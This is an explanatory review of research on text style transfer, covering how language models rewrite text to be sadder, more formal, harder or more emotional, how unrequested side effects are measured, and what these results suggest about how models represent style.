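# Whether language models can change the tone, beauty and emotional effect of text on request, and what this shows about how they represent style

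## What is being asked of the model, and what an answer could show

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting how a given text continues. People often give one a paragraph and ask for a warmer, sadder or plainer version. Researchers call this task text style transfer, which means changing a text's style while keeping its content. For *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, Reif, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) gave 30 members of a creative writing group a story editor with a free-form "rewrite as" box. They collected 333 requests, including "to be warmer", "to be more emotional" and "to be less diabolical". How a model carries out such requests bears on how it represents style. This ability could also help someone manipulate readers, and it may offer some evidence about whether models understand human values.

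An invented example shows what a request involves. The starting sentence is "The town library will close on Friday after 62 years."

- Sadder: "After 62 years, the town library will close its doors for the last time on Friday."
- Warmer: "This Friday we say goodbye to our town library, after 62 years together."
- More formal: "The municipal library will cease operations on Friday, following 62 years of service."
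- More beautiful: "Sixty-two years of lamplight and turning pages end on Friday, when the town library closes."
- More alarming: "By the weekend this town will have no library: after 62 years, it shuts on Friday."

Vocabulary, word order and rhythm changed. The facts should have stayed the same, and all five versions keep the library, the closure, the day and the 62 years. But most also add something. The warm version makes the writer a resident of the town, "municipal" indicates who runs the library, and the lamplight is new. The alarming version implies that the town has no other library, which may be false. Even "for the last time" rules out a reopening that the original left possible.

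### Style, emotional framing and aesthetic quality

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, define style as "how something is said rather than what is said". This definition is workable, but researchers dispute the boundary it draws between style and meaning. Hu, Lee and Aggarwal (2020), in *Text Style Transfer*, note that one of the field's most popular tasks, turning a negative review into a positive one, arguably changes the meaning as well as the style. *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) distinguishes two ways this boundary fails. Rewriting an expert's sentence for lay readers can keep the meaning but lose detail, while flipping a review's sentiment keeps most of the detail but changes the meaning.

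*From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, a survey by Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), gives the usual criteria for success: the output shows the requested attribute, preserves the content and reads as if a person wrote it. Troiano and colleagues decline to define style in general, so evaluators have to decide how much new content to allow. Reif and colleagues told their raters not to penalise changes of meaning that the requested transformation needed, so those raters might accept the added lamplight. It would count as an error in stricter evaluations, which forbid any added information.

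The definition of style also affects what a system learns. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) tried to separate content from style in 20,000 news headlines, using a language model to generate pairs of headlines that shared one and differed in the other. The instruction for "same style" mostly enforced the same grammatical structure, so the "style" that the system learned was largely grammatical structure.

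Emotional framing is wording chosen to make a reader feel a particular way about the same facts or argument. The phrase can also refer to emotional wording added to a prompt in the hope of getting better answers from the model, which is a different subject. *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) reported significant gains from such wording, but later results are weaker. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues put a sentence expressing the user's emotion before questions from six benchmarks and usually found only small changes in accuracy. The largest change in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) was about 2 per cent. These studies measure how well a model answers emotional prompts, not how well it can move a human reader.

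Aesthetic quality means how good or beautiful readers judge a text to be. We always need to specify which readers, since poets and casual readers may rank the same two versions in opposite orders. The usual emotion labels may not capture aesthetic quality. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), a corpus of news headlines labelled for emotion, cites a proposal by Haider and colleagues to add "aesthetic emotions" to the standard list of basic emotions when the text is a work of art.

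### Expressed, perceived and felt emotion

We can ask three separate questions about a text: whether it has the requested property, whether readers notice it, and whether it affects them. For emotion, these questions are about what is expressed, what is perceived and what is felt. A reader can recognize that the library sentence is sad without feeling sad.

Readers often perceive a different emotion from the one the writer expressed. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) asked 1,101 people to label the emotions in their own social media posts, which combined text with a picture, and then asked other people to infer those labels for 1,440 of the posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, individual readers' agreement with the author averaged 0.47, with 0.60 for sadness and 0.35 for surprise. Readers agreed more with one another, at 0.57.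 The gap was widest for joy, where they agreed with each other at 0.82 but with the author at only 0.58. A panel of raters can therefore agree that a text sounds joyful and still be wrong about what its writer meant. When the writer is a language model, the standard is the user's request instead of the author's intention.

Felt emotion is harder to measure. Buechel and Hahn's *EmoBank* (2017) contains about 10,000 English sentences, rated separately for the emotion the writer expresses and the emotion a reader would have. The numerical scales include valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or intense it is). For the reader ratings, Buechel and Hahn asked raters how an average reader would feel, not how they felt themselves, so these ratings are predictions about feeling. For literary texts, *LitArc-Bench* (2026) treats successive ratings from one reading as a single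 trajectory, which suits an emotion that builds over several pages. Emotional effect is also different from persuasion, since an alarming version of a news item may frighten people without changing what they believe or do.

### How a language model produces text

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then recalculates each list using the surrounding tokens. From the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This randomness means that one request can produce many different rewrites, so a single impressive example is weak evidence of the model's ability.

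A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text. You can picture the activations at a given layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If that point tends to move along a particular line as texts become more joyful, researchers call the line a direction for joy.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples or preferences, so that it follows requests as an assistant rather than just continuing text. The finished model can change the style of a text without being asked to. When Reif and colleagues asked their model for a plain paraphrase, raters still scored the results highly as "more formal" and "more melodramatic". A fair test of a request for melodrama therefore compares the output with a neutral rewrite by the same model as well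 as with the original sentence.

### Three hypotheses about style

The word-substitution hypothesis is that a model changes style by swapping in words associated with it and has no more general representation. It began as a design for building systems. Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, observed that a few marker phrases often carry an attribute, so that "The chicken was delicious" needs only "bland" in place of "delicious" to become negative. They scored each phrase *u* for an attribute *v* by a ratio:

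s(u, v) = (count of u in texts with v + λ) / (count of u in texts without v + λ)

Here λ is a constant, set to 1, that keeps rare phrases from producing extreme scores. In restaurant reviews, a phrase with a score above 15 counted as a marker. The system deleted the markers, looked up a similar sentence with the opposite sentiment and used its markers to build a new sentence. Human raters judged 34 per cent of its outputs successful across three datasets, compared with 12 per cent for the best earlier system. Workers who rewrote the restaurant reviews by hand partly followed the same approach, changing 72 per cent of the marker words and keeping 61 per cent of the rest.

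If a model changes tone only by substituting marker words, it should fail when asked to make a paragraph sadder without using any word from a fixed list of sad words. A human writer would use pacing, order and the choice of detail instead. The experimenter has to fix the list in advance. Otherwise a defender of the substitution hypothesis could keep adding phrases that work, such as "for the last time", until the list amounted to a general representation of sadness.

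According to the separable-attribute hypothesis, a model represents attributes such as sadness and formality so that each can vary independently. If so, it should produce unusual combinations as easily as common ones. When a user asks for a sadder text at the same level of formality, the model should be able to keep the formality fixed without making the text less sad than it otherwise could.

According to the bundle hypothesis, a model represents attributes in the combinations common in its training text, so changing one changes others. Linguists have long known that human writing has such combinations. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses Douglas Biber's 1988 framework, which derives six dimensions of variation in English from how 67 features of grammar and vocabulary occur together. One dimension runs from "involved" to "informational" prose. If models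 have learned these patterns, a request should also change attributes the user did not ask to change, and these side effects should follow the correlations in human text. Models should also do worse when asked to combine attributes that rarely occur together.

Kang and Hovy (2019), in *Style is NOT a single variable*, found roughly this pattern in GPT-2, an early model they guided with separate style classifiers. People rated from 1 to 5 how well the output fitted the requested styles.

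| Requested combination | Correlation in human tweets | Rated appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Polite and positive | 0.58 | 3.11 |
| Impolite and negative | 0.63 | 2.89 |
| Polite and negative | 0.17 | 2.52 |
| Impolite and positive | 0.21 | 2.45 |

Four combinations are few, and because Kang and Hovy had trained the classifiers on human text, the pattern may have come from the classifiers rather than from GPT-2. Cho, Yuan and colleagues provide better current evidence, using plain written instructions, in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026). They asked eight models to adopt one style at a time and had another model judge the replies on other styles. When they told Llama 3.1 8B to be friendly in everyday conversation, its reply was judged more professional than a neutral one in 37.6 per cent of 500 comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no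 effect.

The bundle hypothesis predicts this result, but the result is not yet proof of bundles inside the model. Cho and colleagues trace the problem to the replies themselves, where the words and content that make a reply friendly also make it look less professional. Even a writer with perfect separate control over both qualities would face this difficulty, because English has a limited number of ways to be friendly. One check is to give skilled people the same task. If they can write a reply that is friendly and fully professional, and the model cannot, English is not the obstacle. The answer may also differ between attributes. For example, formality might be separable while warmth is tied to several other qualities.

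### From good output to the representation behind it

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the wider difficulty with a driver who must collect the children from school by an unfamiliar route. If the driver arrives, they may have had a map, but they could also have tried every street or had a habit of turning right that happened to lead there. If they never arrive, the map may have been fine and the road closed. Neither success nor failure settles whether there was a representation. Similarly, a model might produce a convincingly sad paragraph from a general representation of sadness or from a large stock of phrases, and a flat paragraph might result from a badly worded request.

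Neural networks can produce identical output from very different internals, and the difference can show up when someone tries to vary one thing at a time. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one produced by an open-ended process of evolution and the other by conventional training. Their internal organisation differed radically. Changing single connections in the evolved network tended to vary meaningful parts of the picture, while in the conventional network, concepts were broken up and mixed together. These are toy networks that each draw one image, so we can learn little from them about how a large language model stores style.

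Behavioural tests can still refute simple hypotheses about how a model rewrites text. If a model wrote sad prose without any of the listed markers of sadness, for example, it could not be relying strictly on word substitution. Readers' judgements establish whether people notice the change and whether it moves them, which measurements inside the model cannot do. Unrequested edits show which attributes the model changes by default, because the user's wording cannot have suggested those changes.

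Activations also show what information the model has available. In *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026), researchers generated 30 varied responses to a prompt, identified the main ways they differed, and compared these with the style changes that eight people had asked for. When the method used only the text, it mostly found differences in length and vocabulary, and 38 per cent of its dimensions matched a human request. The match rate rose to 73 per cent when it used the activations of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. This is evidence that style is more than surface vocabulary, but the evidence is weakened because the text-only version used a different and possibly weaker encoder. The activation-based version also recovered only 44 per cent of what people had asked for.

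A more common method is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict an attribute from the model's activations. A successful probe indicates that the activations contain information about the attribute. However, the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the attribute, such as funerals and hospitals instead of sadness. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) stresses that the evidence is correlational either way, since a model can carry information it never uses.

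To learn whether a model uses the information a probe finds in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. One method is activation steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model writes. Yetman describes a control, due to Jacqueline Harding, that is well suited to the dispute over whether attributes of style are separable or come in bundles. After altering what the model encodes about one property, the experimenter checks whether a probe for another property still gives the same answer. If increasing sadness doesn't change the formality probe's answer, the model represents the two at least partly separately, even if they tend to occur together in English text. A null result, in which the intervention doesn't change the output, is harder to interpret because networks often hold the same information in several places and can make up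 for the loss of one. Even when adding a direction makes the output sadder, the model may not rely on that direction when a user asks for a sadder paragraph.

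## Rewriting tests: does the requested attribute change, and what else changes with it?

Until about 2021, text style transfer systems usually needed training examples of every style they produced. Reif and colleagues avoided this requirement with a single prompt containing seven assorted rewrites. One made a sentence scarier, another made a phrase more flowery, and others moved a scene to France or added the word "snow". The user's sentence and request followed in the same format, and the model continued the pattern. The examples only had to show what rewriting looks like, so the same prompt also worked for requests that none of them covered, such as "more melodramatic" or "include a metaphor".

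The researchers tested the method on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using six kinds of request and 50 sentences from Reddit fiction. Professional raters scored how strongly the style came through, whether the meaning survived, and how fluent the result was. On all three measures, the model's rewrites scored almost as high as the researchers' own. The model failed to return a valid rewrite 25.4 per cent of the time without the seven examples, for instance by replying with a compliment on the user's writing, and 0.6 per cent of the time with them. This suggests that the model could already rewrite text, and that the examples mostly helped it give its answer in the right form.

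Reif and colleagues asked LaMDA to make a sentence about an old man more melodramatic. The model changed the content as well as the tone, removing his weatherbeaten coat and giving him "sunken eyes" from which "the light of life" had faded. The strict word-substitution hypothesis doesn't easily explain this, because the original sentence had no undramatic wording to replace, though the model may still have been inserting stock phrases. LaMDA's rewrites averaged 107 characters, compared with 66 for the originals and 82 for human paraphrases.

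Models fine-tuned to follow instructions no longer need the seven examples. Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?*, asked a range of models to reverse the sentiment of sentences. Given an instruction but no examples, the basic version of Llama 2 7B succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time in English, and the version fine-tuned for chat succeeded 94.0 per cent of the time. The classifier used to judge success was right only 93.4 per cent of the time, so it can't separate good systems at this level. Human raters gave the chat version 4.90 out of 5 for style and 4.86 for content. The chat version did much worse in other languages, succeeding 65.2 per cent of the time in Hindi and 39.0 per cent in Bengali.

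Raters in these evaluations check only the requested style, the meaning and the fluency, so a rewrite that was meant just to be harder can also become more formal and still get full marks.

### Texts as points in a space

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, designed a test that detects unrequested changes. They score each text on four dimensions using fixed formulas. If a human or machine judge did the scoring, some of the measured error might come from the judge instead of the model under test.

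| Attribute | Formula | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty (Flesch-Kincaid grade) | 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59 | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality (Heylighen-Dewaele score) | (% nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles − % pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections + 100) / 2 | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | average run of words before repetition pushes the ratio of distinct words to all words below 0.72 | 44.8 | 128.5 |
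| Length | number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

The two ends of each scale mark the middle 95 per cent of 8,303 texts from news sites, Reddit, novels and television recaps.

Chang and colleagues picked 64 of these texts, spread across the space, and gave each one 32 goals, for 2,048 requests in all. Each goal was a change of 0.1 to 0.7 in three of the four attributes, with the fourth held fixed. A template turned the goal into an ordinary instruction, with "slightly" for changes under 0.2 and "much" for changes over 0.5. The prompt also told the model to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward. Because the goals covered the space evenly, a rare request such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as a common one such as "more formal and longer".

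Let z₀ be the position of the source text, z* the goal and ẑ the output. The requested move is d = z* − z₀, and the remaining error is e = z* − ẑ. If u is the requested move scaled to length 1, then e·u is the part of the error that lies along the requested direction. The three measures are:

steering error = ‖e‖

miscalibration = |e·u| / ‖d‖

orthogonality = ‖e − (e·u)u‖ / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Steering error is the distance between the output and the goal. Miscalibration is how far the output overshot or undershot, as a share of the requested change. Orthogonality is the share of the actual change that was at right angles to the requested one. All three are 0 for a perfect rewrite.

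Suppose we measure only difficulty and formality, and the source text scores 0.3 for difficulty (about grade 6) and 0.4 for formality (52 in the original units). The user asks for a difficulty of 0.7 (about grade 10) with no change in formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 (grade 9) and a formality of 0.7 (60 in the original units).

- The error is e = (0.1, −0.3), so the steering error is √(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.32.
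- The model fell 0.1 short of a requested change of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25.
- The sideways error is 0.3, and the text moved √(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.42 in total, so orthogonality is 0.71.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested move and the actual one, and here that angle is 45 degrees.

Orthogonality also measures errors other than side effects. Suppose someone asks for a text that is much more formal and slightly longer, and gets one that is slightly more formal and much longer. No other attribute has changed, but orthogonality is high because the two requested changes are in the wrong proportion. Most of the main test used requests for three changes at once, so its orthogonality scores combine both kinds of error.

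### Harder texts also become more formal

Chang and colleagues ran the test on four families of models:

- GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1
- Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, with 8 or 70 billion parameters
- two Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on output from its R1 reasoning model
- three sizes of Qwen3

They also tried OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, but reported them separately because these often refused or broke off.

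Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Orthogonality, which measures how far a change strays from the requested direction, hardly improved. The lowest median in the Llama family was 0.718, for Llama 3.3 70B, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the requested and actual changes. Random moves in four dimensions would have a median of about 0.91, so the models followed the requests, but only loosely. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for a baseline that picked levels at random.

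The clearest evidence of side effects comes from requests to change reading difficulty that did not mention formality. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to make texts harder to read, it also made them more formal, even though the prompt said to change nothing else.

As the bundle hypothesis predicts, Llama 3.3 70B did worse when asked to move the two attributes in opposite directions. Its median steering error was 0.404 for requests that followed the usual correlation, such as harder and more formal, and 0.535 for requests that went against it, such as harder but less formal. GPT-4.1, Qwen3 32B and the larger DeepSeek model showed the same pattern. Unlike Kang and Hovy's GPT-2, these models were following plain instructions, so a separate classifier can't explain the pattern.

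When asked to make a casual Reddit post more formal and easier to read, Llama 3.1 8B made it more formal but harder to read. It replaced "i know x from high school" with a sentence that began "The individual in question, who shall be referred to as X". Replacing pronouns and verbs with nouns raised the formality score, but the nouns were long. The average word went from 1.1 syllables to 1.7, which adds about seven school grades to the reading level given by the difficulty formula, and the sentences stayed as long as before.

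This is partly because formal nouns in English tend to be longer than pronouns, but a writer could compensate with shorter sentences, which the model did not do. The result therefore fits the bundle hypothesis. Some goals may be impossible for anyone to reach, though, because Chang and colleagues kept each attribute within its normal range, and some combinations of normal values may not exist in readable prose.

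### Better prompts, more attempts and further training

Chang and colleagues tried eight prompt wordings with Llama 3.1 8B. Some had the model plan its edits first, and some added concrete advice such as combining short sentences or avoiding contractions. The wording that reduced miscalibration most gave such advice and left out the instruction to change nothing else. It lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Orthogonality stayed high under every wording. The instruction to change nothing else reduced it somewhat, but also made the model change the requested attribute less, so reducing one error seems to increase the other.

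Results improved with best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N versions and a program keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median steering error of 0.404 and a median orthogonality of 0.673. Both were better than the best single-attempt results from any of the models, which were 0.429 (GPT-4.1) and 0.718 (Llama 3.3 70B). Chang and colleagues went up to 128 attempts, but each doubling beyond four lowered the median steering error by at most 0.031.

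Even a small model sometimes produces a rewrite that changes the requested attribute with little change to the others. This counts against the strongest form of the bundle hypothesis, that the model cannot separate the attributes at all. However, rewrites vary at random, and a program that selects them by formula will also select some that score well because of chance differences in sentence length. For separate control to be usable, the model would have to produce well-separated rewrites when asked, without anyone searching for them.

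Reinforcement learning is meant to make the rare good rewrites common. The model writes many rewrites, a program scores each by its steering error, and training raises the probability of the better ones. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way using only two attributes, difficulty and formality, and each training request changed only one of them. They then tested the model on 1,024 requests about texts it had not trained on. The table gives means, which are not comparable with the medians above because these requests were simpler.

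| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training greatly improved the amount of change and left orthogonality about the same. But orthogonality was misleadingly low before training, because the model returned the source text unchanged for 135 of the 1,024 requests (13.2 per cent), and a copy has no side effects. After training, the model stopped copying, and its rewrites shared much less wording with their sources. It was therefore making much larger changes, with about the same proportion of unrequested change.

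Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests to change both attributes, a kind of request it had never seen in training. Before training, mean orthogonality was 0.216 for requests that followed the usual correlation and 0.330 for requests that went against it, a gap of 0.114. After training, the gap was 0.005. They take this as a sign that the model controls the two attributes more independently, but I would put less weight on it.

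The gap closed mainly because orthogonality on the usual combinations rose to 0.322, while on the unusual ones it fell only to 0.317. Training made the side effects similar for both kinds of request, but did not reduce them much for the unusual combinations.

In individual cases, the trained model separated the attributes. It made the Reddit post more formal by using somewhat longer words, averaging 1.4 syllables, and offset them by cutting the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which the untrained model had not done. This goes well beyond swapping marker words, although the training rewarded exactly these quantities.

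Another rewrite shows a weakness in the formulas. Asked to make a news story much more informal, the trained model wrote that a singer was "totally getting roasted" on Twitter and filled the text with "like" and "you know". These fillers lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the difficulty score from grade 9.9 to 12.6. Few readers would find the chatty version almost three school grades harder. The formula can register side effects that readers might not notice, and it could also miss some that they would. Chang and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B compare originals with rewrites and judge which was harder or more formal. Its judgements agreed with the formulas about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

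### Tests on newer models

The newest models in that study date from spring 2025. Later studies have tested related tasks on newer models, but mostly small or inexpensive ones. Their results may therefore understate what the strongest current models can do.

In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash to write passages at one of five reading levels. With a single prompt, the models hit the right level in only 21 to 32 per cent of cases. They exaggerated in both directions, writing passages that were 1.7 to 3.2 school grades too easy at the two lowest levels and 8.6 to 11.6 grades too hard at the two highest.

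These errors were easy to correct once a program measured them. In a second experiment, the program computed the difficulty of an existing passage, had the model replace words or restructure sentences, and rejected edits that lost too many names, numbers or keywords. With GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, this method reached the target difficulty in 92.5 to 98.8 per cent of runs, after fewer than two rounds of editing on average. Zhou and colleagues point out that the program optimised the same score that defined success, so the result does not show that people found the passages easier or harder. But it does suggest that missing a requested difficulty level reveals little about how a model represents difficulty. A human writer would also struggle to hit grade 9 without calculating it. Side effects are more informative, because a writer can notice that a text has become stiff without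 using a formula.

Small models may appear to control the degree of a style when they are copying a nearby example. *GenCtrl* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B five sentences with their formality scores and asked for a new sentence at a precise level. The model generally picked the example with the nearest score and stayed close to it. Asked for a formality of 25.65 per cent, it offered "wow i'm so tired of this weather", when one of the examples was "Wow I'm so tired". After feedback on its score, it eventually reached 25.24. When the target was 96.31, it produced four sentences in a row that scored above 99 and got no closer. This evidence comes from three sampled conversations with one small model.

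No formula measures qualities such as humour, so researchers need a judge. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked three models for texts at five levels of one such quality, first alone and then together with a second quality. GPT-4.1 compared the outputs in pairs, and its judgments agreed fairly well with those of human raters. The score is the correlation between the requested order and the judged order, where 1 means perfect control and 0 means none. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 12B writing stories.

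| Quality measured (second quality) | Requested alone | Second quality fixed | Second quality varying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality (assertiveness) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Humour (persuasiveness) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Persuasiveness (humour) | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Clarity (politeness) | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Control of formality barely declined, while control of clarity collapsed. This suggests that some pairs of attributes are nearly separable and others are not. The amount of interference also depended on the model. On the same task, Qwen3 14B kept a correlation of 0.74 for clarity when politeness was fixed.

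Most of the loss appeared even when the second quality stayed at one level. The second instruction may compete with the first, or leave too little room in the text to vary the first quality. If asking for politeness simply changed clarity too, a constant level of politeness should have shifted the clarity of all five texts by a similar amount and kept their order. *From Instruction to Output* (2026), a review of prompting methods, reports more generally that prompts work well for one dimension of style, but that when they ask for several at once, the output tends to favour one over the others.

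When a request names only one style, newer models still show the side effect that Cho and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. Of their eight models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, six gave less professional replies when asked to be friendly. The effect was strong in Gemma 4 31B, whose friendly replies were judged more professional than its neutral ones in only 16 per cent of comparisons.

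Asking the same model to be friendly but professional raised the figure to 61 per cent. So the model could combine the two styles, and part of the side effect arose because the original request hadn't specified professionalism. But naming the neglected style usually weakened the original one. Across all the models, it raised the neglected style's win rate by an average of 28.5 percentage points and lowered the original style's by 13.5. Fine-tuning the models on preferred replies gave a similar gain but lowered the original style's win rate by 26.9 points. In the replies examined closely, professionalism recovered as warm words like "wonderful" became rarer.

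### Do the side effects follow human writing?

The link between difficulty and formality fits the bundle hypothesis, because harder texts written by people are often more formal too. Two other findings fit it less well.

Chang and colleagues used all the rewrites from their 128-attempt experiment to predict each attribute of the output from the source text and the instruction. They then checked how the unexplained variation in one attribute correlated with that in another. If Llama 3.1 8B had only carried over the correlations in the source texts, these correlations should have been similar. Many had the opposite sign, which suggests that the model adds its own connections between attributes. The comparison is rough because the 64 source texts were chosen to cover the space evenly, so they represent the model's training data poorly.

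Cho and colleagues also found that some side effects reverse when the two attributes are swapped. Asking for a helpful reply made it more outgoing, but asking for an outgoing reply made it less helpful. Asking for an expert reply made it seem more curious, while asking for a curious one made it seem less expert. A correlation has the same sign whichever attribute comes first, so a model that only reproduced correlations between pairs of styles should not behave like this. Cho and colleagues suggest that each label produces its own set of habits. A helpful reply offers further assistance, which sounds outgoing, whereas an outgoing reply may contain friendly talk instead of the answer.

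In that explanation, qualities still come in bundles, but the bundles are tied to the words of the request. "Outgoing" would produce a familiar kind of reply with its usual content, rather than just raising one quality and its correlates. Word substitution could still play some part, since each bundle includes vocabulary. The limits of English are also a possible cause. If skilled writers could produce the harder but less formal version as accurately as the harder and more formal one, the difference between 0.535 and 0.404 would be due to the models.

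## How far emotional tone moves when more is requested

Chang and colleagues could score difficulty and formality with fixed formulas, but there are no such formulas for sadness or excitement. Researchers usually train a second, smaller model to score emotional tone instead. The scores for valence (pleasantness) and arousal (intensity) each run from −1 to +1. Fury has low valence and high arousal, while contentment has high valence and low arousal.

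Kim (2026), in *VA-DPO*, built such a scorer from RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. Kim trained it on the human ratings in EmoBank, rescaled linearly from 1 to 5 onto −1 to 1. On sentences kept out of the training, the scorer's agreement with human ratings was 0.79 for valence and 0.55 for arousal, where 1 is perfect, so results about arousal are less certain than results about valence.

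### Requests from −1 to +1

Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, used this kind of scorer on Llama 3.1 8B after training it to write to emotional targets. A tag before each prompt gave the target valence and arousal. They kept the prompt the same, held one target at 0, moved the other from −1 to +1, and scored the replies.

The gain is the slope of the line that best fits those scores. If t is the requested value, a is the score of the reply, and t̄ and ā are their averages, then for one prompt:

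gain = Σ (t − t̄)(a − ā) / Σ (t − t̄)²

A gain of 1 means that the emotion moves exactly as far as requested, and 0 means that it doesn't respond. Averaged over all the prompts, Kim and Khalid's gain was 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. When the request was for a valence of +1, the replies averaged about 0.19, or 3.4 out of 5 on EmoBank's original scale, where 3 is neutral.

The correlation between requested and measured valence was 0.94. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so it can be high even when the line is shallow. For example, if requests of −1, 0 and 1 yield scores of −0.25, 0.02 and 0.27, the correlation is above 0.99, although the scores span only about a quarter of the requested range.

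- The top of the gain formula is (−1)(−0.263) + (0)(0.007) + (1)(0.257) = 0.52, and the bottom is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the gain is 0.26.
- The correlation is 0.52 / √(2 × 0.1353), which is above 0.99.

If all three scores were ten times smaller, the correlation would be the same and the gain would be 0.026.

Many tests of emotional writing can't detect this failure. Labroo and colleagues checked only whether five requested levels came out in the right order. In *AI with Emotions*, Ishikawa and Yoshino (2025) gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, numerical targets for valence and arousal, but scored only the kind of emotion in the answers, not its intensity. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), prompts for one of six emotions produced the right one about 99 per cent of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how strong the emotion was.

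### Why the replies stay close to neutral

Kim and Khalid trained their model with direct preference optimisation. For each prompt and target, the original model writes several replies, and the scorer measures how far each one is from the target. Training then takes pairs of these replies and makes the closer one more probable and the other less probable.

This method depends on what the original model writes. Kim and Khalid found that the most extreme candidate for each prompt was, on average, only about 0.22 from neutral in valence and 0.13 in arousal. If the target is 1 and the best candidate scores 0.2, the training has no very joyful text to reward. Most of the targets were also near neutral, because they came from ordinary sentences in EmoBank.

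Another possible cause is that the model makes poor use of numbers written as text. To check this, Kim and Khalid replaced the tag with a small network that turned the two target values directly into extra input for the model. The valence gain was no better, at 0.20 to 0.21. This makes the tag a less likely cause, but the new format also did worse on ordinary targets, so it may have been a poorer way to pass on the request.

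They then tried to make the candidates more extreme by spreading the targets evenly over both scales, drawing 16 candidates for each prompt, and raising the sampling temperature, which makes less probable words more likely. The last column of the table is the average error in valence for requests at the ends of the scale, from 0.9 to 1 in either direction.

| Model and training | Valence gain | Arousal gain | Error at the extremes |
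|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, EmoBank targets | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, evenly spread targets | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, evenly spread targets and more varied candidates | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-8B, evenly spread targets and more varied candidates | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

One prompt was the headline "Canadian breakthrough offers hope on autism", with a target valence of 0.44. The reply changed from "a very encouraging development" to "I'm thrilled to hear about the latest breakthrough", and its valence score rose from 0.23 to 0.37.

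The remedy raised Llama's valence gain by about half, but the valence of its replies still moved less than half as far as requested. Llama's arousal gain hardly improved and varied a lot between training runs. Its most extreme candidates for arousal still averaged only about 0.15, which fits the proposed cause. But Kim and Khalid changed the targets, the temperature and the number of candidates at the same time, and did not measure how much each contributed.

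### How much weight the figure can bear

The gain of 0.26 comes from a small model trained on emotional targets, so it does not measure how a frontier model responds when simply asked for a sadder paragraph. The scoring was automatic, and no one checked whether readers noticed the requested intensity. A second scorer showed the same shortfall, but it relied on the same EmoBank ratings.

The scorer may account for part of the shortfall. It was trained to minimise squared error, which tends to pull its scores towards the average when a text is hard to score, and that would lower the measured gain. The effect should be greater for arousal, where the scorer is weaker. A score of +1 also corresponds to an average rating of 5 out of 5, which few texts would get. Kim and Khalid did not test human writers, who might also fall well short of a gain of 1.

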